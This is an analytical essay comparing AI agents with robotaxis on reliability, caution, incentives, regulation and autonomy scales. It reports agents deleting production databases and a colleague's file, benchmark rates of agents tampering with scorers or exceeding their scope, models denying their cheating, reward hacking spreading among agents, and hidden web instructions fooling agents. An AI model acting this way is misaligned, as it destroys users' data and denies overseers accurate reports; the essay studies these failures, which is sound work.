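Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a database costs $100,000 and that asking the user for confirmation costs $1 of their time. By the rule from the left-turn example, the agent should delete without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below one in 100,000. If the user can undo the deletion for $500, the threshold rises to one in 500. The agent can then ask much less often and still cause smaller losses.

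None of this improves the agent's judgment. An agent that deletes a database to fix an unrelated problem could do it again, and the delay helps only if someone notices in time. Crane himself blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He pointed out that Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. When blame is divided this way, the model's developer may feel little pressure.

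Two incidents can't show how common such failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI classifier labeled 43 percent of them as overeagerness and 17 percent as destructive actions, and rated 3.4 percent as severe. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that incident reports give no failure rate unless someone also records how much the systems were used. Waymo's crash count would likewise give no crash rate without its mileage. The collection also has no category for agents that ask too often, so it can't show whether users find that a bigger nuisance than these failures.

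### Reliability over 24 months

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton measured dependability more systematically in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier written about the "capability-reliability gap."

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests. The researchers used 26 of the τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agent's tools fail. They also asked the agent after each task how confident it was, and used another AI model to check for rule violations.

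From this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how well it does.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

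The metric for outcome consistency starts from *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. The score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 on it, and so does one that always fails. Three invented agents illustrate the effect:

| Agent | Results over five runs of each task | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
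|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks, always fails at 40 | 60% | 1.00 |
| B | Succeeds 3 times out of 5 at every task | 60% | 0.04 |
| C | Succeeds 4 times out of 5 at every task | 80% | 0.36 |

A and B are equally accurate, but a user can learn which tasks not to give A, while B may fail at any task. C is less consistent than A even though it fails half as often, so a low consistency score doesn't always mean a less useful agent.

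Calibration measures whether an agent that says it is 90 percent sure is right 90 percent of the time. The researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps, weighting each by its number of tasks, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose an agent claims 90 percent confidence on 60 tasks and gets 33 right (55 percent), then claims 60 percent confidence on another 40 and gets 24 right (60 percent). The average gap is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.21, so the score is 0.79.

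To decide when to ask for help, an agent needs to know which tasks it is likely to get wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. An agent that claims 70 percent confidence on every task and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks to check. The study therefore also measures discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Discrimination is the closest of the twelve metrics to judgment, but the match is imperfect because the agents stated their confidence after finishing a task, when it would have been too late to ask whether to delete something.

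Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when someone just reworded the instructions.

Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The study therefore provides better evidence that agents have learned to respect limits than that they can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

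The researchers excluded safety, one of the areas of progress, from the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. That choice is sensible, but it makes the improvement look smaller. They also designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, so a model that fails at far fewer tasks can get much the same reliability score as its predecessor. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, so a commercial product built on the same model might behave differently.

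The uneven progress may reflect what developers were trying to improve. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but can't confirm it because the companies don't publish their training methods.

### Cheating from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have all since released stronger ones. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results for some of these newer models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary to finish the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space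 in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
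| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in the table mean little. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for its public tests itself. Neither the imprecision nor Gray Swan's business with developers can explain a gap of almost eighty to one between the best and worst models.

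If customers strongly punished cheating, a model that cheats in half of its test runs would be hard to sell. The spread in cheating rates suggests that developers don't all face the same strong pressure, but it doesn't rule out a weaker or newer one. Waymo's and Cruise's early crash rates in San Francisco also differed widely before regulators took Cruise off the road. And customers could hardly have reacted to Gray Swan's comparison before it came out.

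Differences within companies are more encouraging. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pressure from customers could explain this, but developers also have their own reasons to reduce cheating. They train agents by rewarding results, so an agent that fakes its results spoils the training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes Anthropic's finding in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

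The companies also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. This looks more like companies choosing different priorities than one market pushing them all the same way.

The cheating score measures only one of the two errors. An agent that stopped and asked for help in every scenario would get a perfect score of zero but be useless. A low score could therefore come from more hesitation or from better judgment.

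Results also depend heavily on the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted a model as cheating if it went outside a task's permitted scope or broke the rules. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Agents also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When a reviewing AI had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't rely on test scores from agents that worked alone.

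### Why products ask less

Users, by contrast, push agents toward less caution. An agent that asks permission before every command keeps interrupting the person whose time it is supposed to save, and users soon stop reading the requests.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. They may still be reading the requests, because most may be harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives better evidence of how users supervise the agent. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something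 looked wrong. That works only if they keep paying attention, which Uber's operator in Tempe failed to do.

Anthropic has responded by making its agent ask for permission less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes confining the agent to a restricted area where it can work freely, which cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's own use. Anthropic's later auto mode has another AI model check actions and block those that look dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

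Asking users to approve fewer actions can make them better supervisors, but only if the product drops the right requests. In a hypothetical case, an agent requests approval for 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a tired user reads one request in ten carefully. The user will catch one harmful action on average. If the product asks only about the 100 riskiest actions, including 9 of the harmful ones, and the user reads half of the requests carefully, the user will catch four or five. If the product instead picked 100 actions at random, the user would usually catch none. Fewer requests can therefore reflect either better judgment or carelessness.

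Waymo faced similar complaints from passengers and other drivers before it made its cars more assertive. Its passengers couldn't change how the cars drove and could only complain or take an Uber. Many users of coding agents can turn off permission requests, so if a developer insists on caution, its customers may disable it or choose a rival's product. Customers who hold other people's data, as PocketOS did, are also accepting less caution on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

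An agent can also fail to ask for confirmation when it is supposed to. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### Regulators, courts and insurers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

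The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A deception case depends on whether the company misled its customers, so a developer can reduce its risk by promising less or disclosing more, without improving its agents. Cruise's fines were similar in that they all concerned what the company had reported. An unfairness case could address the harm itself.

Legal rulings can make a business pay for the mistakes of an AI system it uses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Such liability gives an airline a reason to demand a better chatbot, but it puts pressure on the developer only if the airline can tell good products from bad ones or has a contract that makes the developer cover the loss.

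Insurers could charge less for safer agents, but some have tried to avoid the risk instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An exclusion makes businesses more careful about using agents, but it doesn't reward a developer whose agents rarely do damage. The risk from robotaxis is easier to price because Swiss Re could compare Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers.

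### What buyers can see

There is demand for dependable agents. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. Businesses that run agents without checking their work have especially good reason to pay for reliability.

However, they can't easily compare products. Benchmarks for agents typically report one accuracy figure from a single run, so a consistent agent and an erratic one can get the same score. Developers also produce most of the public safety data on their own models.

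Launch documents cover safety, but much of that coverage concerns dangers other than an agent's routine mistakes. OpenAI published a long safety report, called a system card, with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with topics that include biological and cyber threats, AI that improves itself, an index of capabilities, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These topics matter a great deal, but they are of limited use to a company that wants to know how often an agent will delete the wrong file.

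Gray Swan hopes its tracker will help businesses compare such risks before they adopt a model. A well-known ranking could also distort what developers do, as California's disengagement count did. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. A developer could improve its place in the cheating ranking by training its agents to give up sooner. Buyers would notice only if the tests also counted how often agents stopped or asked for permission when they should have continued.

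## Where the comparison between cars and agents fails

As courts, insurers and buyers learn more about agents, developers may face some of the pressure they now lack. Other differences from robotaxis will probably last because they come from the work agents do and how companies sell them. Most of these differences weaken the pressure toward better judgment, though a few strengthen it.

### No miles to count

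A robotaxi company can divide its crashes by its miles and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same streets. This comparison is possible because police and insurers were already counting crashes, and city miles are roughly alike. Insurers and outside researchers could therefore check Waymo's claims.

Agents have no unit of work comparable to the mile. Correcting a typo and moving a company's payroll to new software each count as one task. There is no human baseline either, because no agency records how many databases human programmers delete per thousand tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that researchers don't agree on what an agent is. OpenAI stresses that agents complete tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Lassiter and Bent also call the evaluation of agents "siloed."

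Some narrow measures count both kinds of error. MultiCAT-Bench, a test of how agents use software tools, marks a response correct if the agent calls the right tools with the right settings, or if it needs no tool and calls none. The Tool Dexterity Index gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities.

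Such points set a level of caution, even if no one intended it. Suppose an agent scores zero when it rightly leaves a tool alone, and let *q* be the probability that using the tool is right. Using it earns 2*q* − 1 on average, and leaving it alone earns −0.5*q*, so the agent scores higher on average by using the tool whenever *q* is above 0.4. That threshold is reasonable for a calculator but dangerously low for a tool that deletes files.

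Agents have one advantage over robotaxis. They can leave a log of every command, and a developer can often rerun the same task with a new model in a copy of the original system, whereas a robotaxi company can only approximate a real street. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that automatically searches logs for shortcuts agents take to raise their scores. But the logs of real work belong to customers and developers, who rarely have to show them to anyone, while robotaxi companies must report their crashes. Until agent developers face a similar duty, buyers will find it hard to reward good judgment because they can't compare agents on it.

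### A product for almost any task

The California DMV could bar Waymo from freeways and leave its city service running because robotaxis work within a defined operational design domain. Companies sell general agents for almost any task. The same model may write code, book travel and answer customers' complaints, and if it fails at one of these, nobody has the power to bar it from that task alone. The developer therefore loses less when its agent does badly at one kind of work.

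Customers can set boundaries themselves. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by ExxonMobil employees, describes how the company's reviewers can do this. The reviewers first assess what an agent can technically do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. They then lower the level they allow until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even when a person starts every task, the system needs a redesign before anyone uses it. In one case, the company held a data engineering agent below the level it was capable of. Zheng and colleagues expect most uses to stay in the lowest three of their five levels.

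ExxonMobil has standard questionnaires and trained risk advisers for such decisions. A small company such as PocketOS may have neither, and it can give an agent broad access in a few minutes.

Judgment is also more valuable in an agent that handles a wide range of tasks. Engineers can draw the boundary of a robotaxi's service area on a map, and the car only has to check whether it is inside. A general agent often has to recognize that a task is beyond its abilities. Customers who use one agent for many kinds of work have a reason to pay for that judgment, even if no regulator requires it.

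### Stopping halfway

For a robotaxi in trouble, stopping is normally safer than driving on, although it did harm during the San Francisco blackout. For an agent, waiting before it starts a task is safer still, because it doesn't block traffic as a stopped car can. But stopping partway through a task may be worse than either finishing it or never starting.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It switches the shop's website to the new database, copies half of the records, becomes unsure and stops. Half of the customers can no longer log in, although they could before the move and would have been able to once it was finished.

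Under the left-turn rule, the right level of caution can change greatly during a task, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose botching the move would cost $100,000. Before the move starts, asking the owner would cost $1 of their time, so the agent should go ahead without asking only if the chance of botching it is below one in 100,000. Halfway through, an answer takes hours to arrive and the broken website would cost $10,000 in the meantime, so the agent should continue unless the chance of botching the move is above 10 percent. The Cruise car that braked in the middle of a left turn in 2022 had a similar problem.

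Programmers can prevent some of these half-finished states with a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. But a transaction can't undo a sent email or a payment to another company's bank.

This difference favors judgment over mere caution. A developer can't satisfy customers by making its agent stop more often, because the agent also has to raise its doubts at the right moment. An off switch doesn't solve the problem either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy. At the highest, the user's only control is an emergency off switch, and the paper leaves open how developers should design it.

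### Who sees the damage and who pays

Robotaxis make their mistakes on public roads, where strangers can film them. A media report alerted NHTSA to the school bus problem in Atlanta. An agent usually makes its mistakes inside a customer's company, which may prefer to keep quiet. The public knows about the deletions at Replit and PocketOS because the people affected wrote about them. Other buyers and regulators presumably never hear of many similar cases, so each failure puts less pressure on the developer than a robotaxi's would.

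Market pressure to prevent damage can be more direct for agent developers than for robotaxi companies. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi didn't choose the company, so courts and regulators have to make the company consider pedestrians' safety. The buyer of a coding agent often bears the loss from its mistakes and can switch to a competitor the next day. This gives the developer a strong incentive to prevent mistakes that the buyer would notice and could trace to the agent, so market pressure should work best against sudden, obvious failures. It works poorly when the loss falls on the buyer's own customers, as it partly did at PocketOS.

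### Many companies behind one action

Waymo develops its driving software, runs the fleet and is responsible for remote assistance, so it can't easily blame anyone else when its cars drive badly. Walker Smith and Wansley argue that fleets are also easier to regulate than private cars, because a fleet owner can follow complicated rules more easily than an individual can, and a few companies put up less political resistance than tens of millions of car owners. They think this partly explains why governments have demanded more incident reports and higher insurance from robotaxi companies than from ordinary drivers. They also warn that new rules will become harder to impose once the technology is widespread and popular.

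Agents are closer to private cars in this respect. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the hosting, and PocketOS connected them. Any of the four might have prevented the loss, and each could blame the other three. Suppose they split a $100,000 loss equally, and a $40,000 improvement to the model would have prevented it. The improvement would save the four companies $60,000 in total, but it would cost the model's developer $15,000 more than its $25,000 share of the loss.

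Contracts can move the cost back to the developer. A large business can demand that a supplier pay for certain losses or accept limits on what its agent may do. To enforce these terms, both sides need to be able to check whether the agent failed, which is easier if the contract says it "deletes no records without approval" than if it says it "uses good judgment." Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to change a supplier's standard terms.

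### Permission in advance

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities check new models before they go on sale. Walker Smith and Wansley think this contrast is real but often overstated. States such as California also require robotaxi companies to get permits before they expand.

The developer of a coding agent can release it to every customer on the same day without any agency's permission, so pressure on the developer begins only after something goes wrong. This weakens the incentive to fix rare failures early, when the developer has seen few of them and customers have seen none.

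Feng and colleagues propose a form of advance permission that would suit agents. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent never acts more independently than a stated level. If the agent passed private tests, it would get an "autonomy certificate" valid only for a specific set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, would require a renewal. The certificate would limit an agent much as an operational design domain limits a car, but customers connect agents to new tools all the time. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates, but a single new tool can matter more than a new model.

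Some uses of agents already need advance permission, because the law has long required a license for certain jobs. Medicine is the clearest example.

### People who try to fool the system

In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. They had to walk up to each car, whereas someone who hides instructions on a web page can reach every agent that reads the page.

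An attacker also makes average failure rates misleading. An agent that reads 1,000 random web pages a day and mishandles one in a million will fail about once every three years. But an attacker who discovers wording that fools the agent can put it on thousands of pages, and the agent may then fail every day. Crash rates are more dependable because few people on the road are trying to cause a crash.

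Attacks push developers toward caution more than toward judgment. A hard limit, such as requiring confirmation for every payment, works even when the agent doesn't recognize an attack. Utah relied on such limits in a trial of Doctronic's AI system for prescription renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside team attacked the system and found possible weaknesses. The state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that "hard stops" would keep the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorization.

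### When mistakes are cheap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent saves $100 of work when it succeeds and costs $20 to check and undo when it fails. A customer gains from using it if it fails less than 83 percent of the time. If a robotaxi trip earns $5 and a crash costs $500,000, the company gains only if fewer than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. Developers can therefore sell agents long before the agents are dependable and use the revenue to improve them, though competition still rewards better agents.

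However, some software errors cost far more than a car crash. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No AI agent caused that, but an agent with permission to publish updates could make a similar mistake. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a code repository, which people can reverse, with one that sends commands to a chemical process, which they can't.

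How much damage an error does therefore depends on what a customer connects to the agent, and the same model may do both jobs. Its developer will hear mostly from the many customers for whom mistakes do little harm and who want fewer interruptions. If the developer adjusts the model to please them, the model may become too bold for the chemical plant. A model that could tell the two settings apart would serve both kinds of customer.

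### Borrowing driving's levels

SAE International's scale of driving automation runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, the driver has to stay engaged. Robotaxis are at level 4, which means they need no driver under certain conditions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted this scale to agents and added three others. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity covers how many subgoals it has to balance, and generality how many kinds of task it can do. They rated a Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with access to software tools, from 0 to 5:

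| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The added scales show differences that a single level would hide. Waymo's efficacy is higher because a car acts directly on the physical world, often irreversibly. But the efficacy scale sorts settings into simulated ones, ones where a person has to carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical ones, and a live database doesn't fit well into any of these. An agent can delete real records without a person carrying out its suggestion or a physical object moving, and the loss may be permanent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scale might need to include speed and reversibility.

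Feng and colleagues base their levels on the role of the user, who becomes less involved at each step:

1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice while the agent takes the lead.
4. An approver responds only when the agent is stuck or wants to take a consequential action.
5. An observer can watch the agent or shut it off.

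They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. But their proposed test partly undoes this separation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a user adds approvals, then advice, then more help, and the agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass. An agent that is designed to work alone but does its job badly would therefore get a low autonomy level, even though it never asks the user anything.

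Zheng and colleagues make the related complaint that scales modeled on driving confuse what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. They also point out that Feng and colleagues give no procedure for weighing the consequences of a mistake. In Zheng and colleagues' own framework, the decision about how much autonomy to allow depends partly on reversibility.

None of these scales measures judgment. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo both ran level 4 cars in San Francisco, with very different crash rates. Two agents could likewise both be required to ask for approval before consequential actions, while only one recognizes which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list recognizing these actions as an open problem, along with users who approve requests without reading them.

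The scales for agents also lack the fallback requirement found in the driving scale. A level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. When an agent at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 4 goes outside the conditions it was designed for, a person is supposed to provide oversight, but the scale doesn't specify what state the agent should leave its work in until that person responds.

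### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A trial that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, resembles the way California lets robotaxi companies expand. In the trial, Nolla Health uses an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The system can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

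The trial has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes using the company's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
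| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

ASCO AI in Oncology reports more frequent reviews, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. In either account, the first stage resembles testing with a safety driver, and the short treatment list works as an operational design domain.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The company says its system had already reached 96 percent agreement. The 95 percent target can still separate a good system from a mediocre one. If each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription, a system that truly agrees with physicians 96 percent of the time has about a 79 percent chance of meeting the target, while one that agrees 90 percent of the time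 has about a 6 percent chance.

The safety target is less informative. By the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation, even if none of 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about one in 170. This uncertainty is tolerable mainly because skin treatments for acne rarely do serious harm.

The two targets together reward judgment better than either would alone. Nolla could avoid adverse events by sending every doubtful patient to a physician, but in the second stage a physician reviews every case and could object to needless referrals. If "escalation" means that the system referred a patient to a physician, those referrals stay visible in the third stage too, whereas California's robotaxi reports don't show ordinary hesitation.

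Responsibility is also clearer than it was at PocketOS. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output, and its exemption from state rules covers only the services in its approved proposal. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah also arranged for outside evaluators.

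The state's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

It is too early to know how well Nolla's system works, but Utah's earlier trial with Doctronic shows that the stages can hold a company back. That trial covers renewals of 192 drugs, and physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. About three months after the trial began, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

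A general coding agent differs from Nolla's system in most of these respects:

| | Nolla's acne system | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A short list of treatments | Any command its access allows |
| Standard of comparison | A physician's decision about the same patient | Often none |
| When unsure | A physician can take over while the patient waits | It may leave work half done |
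| Responsibility | One company, by contract | Split among several companies |
| Expansion | After the state approves each stage | As fast as customers adopt it |

The short list and the need for permission contributed most to the difference in oversight. Low risk doesn't explain it, because many coding mistakes also do little harm. With a short list, physicians can say whether they would have made the same choice, which makes a 95 percent target meaningful. Because the company needs permission, it can't expand if it misses the target.

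A business could copy much of this for a coding agent. It could limit the agent to updating software libraries and have a programmer approve the first 100 updates and review the next 400 after they are made. It could then count both bad updates and needless requests for help. But the business would have to set this up itself, and nobody would stop it from skipping the approvals and reviews.
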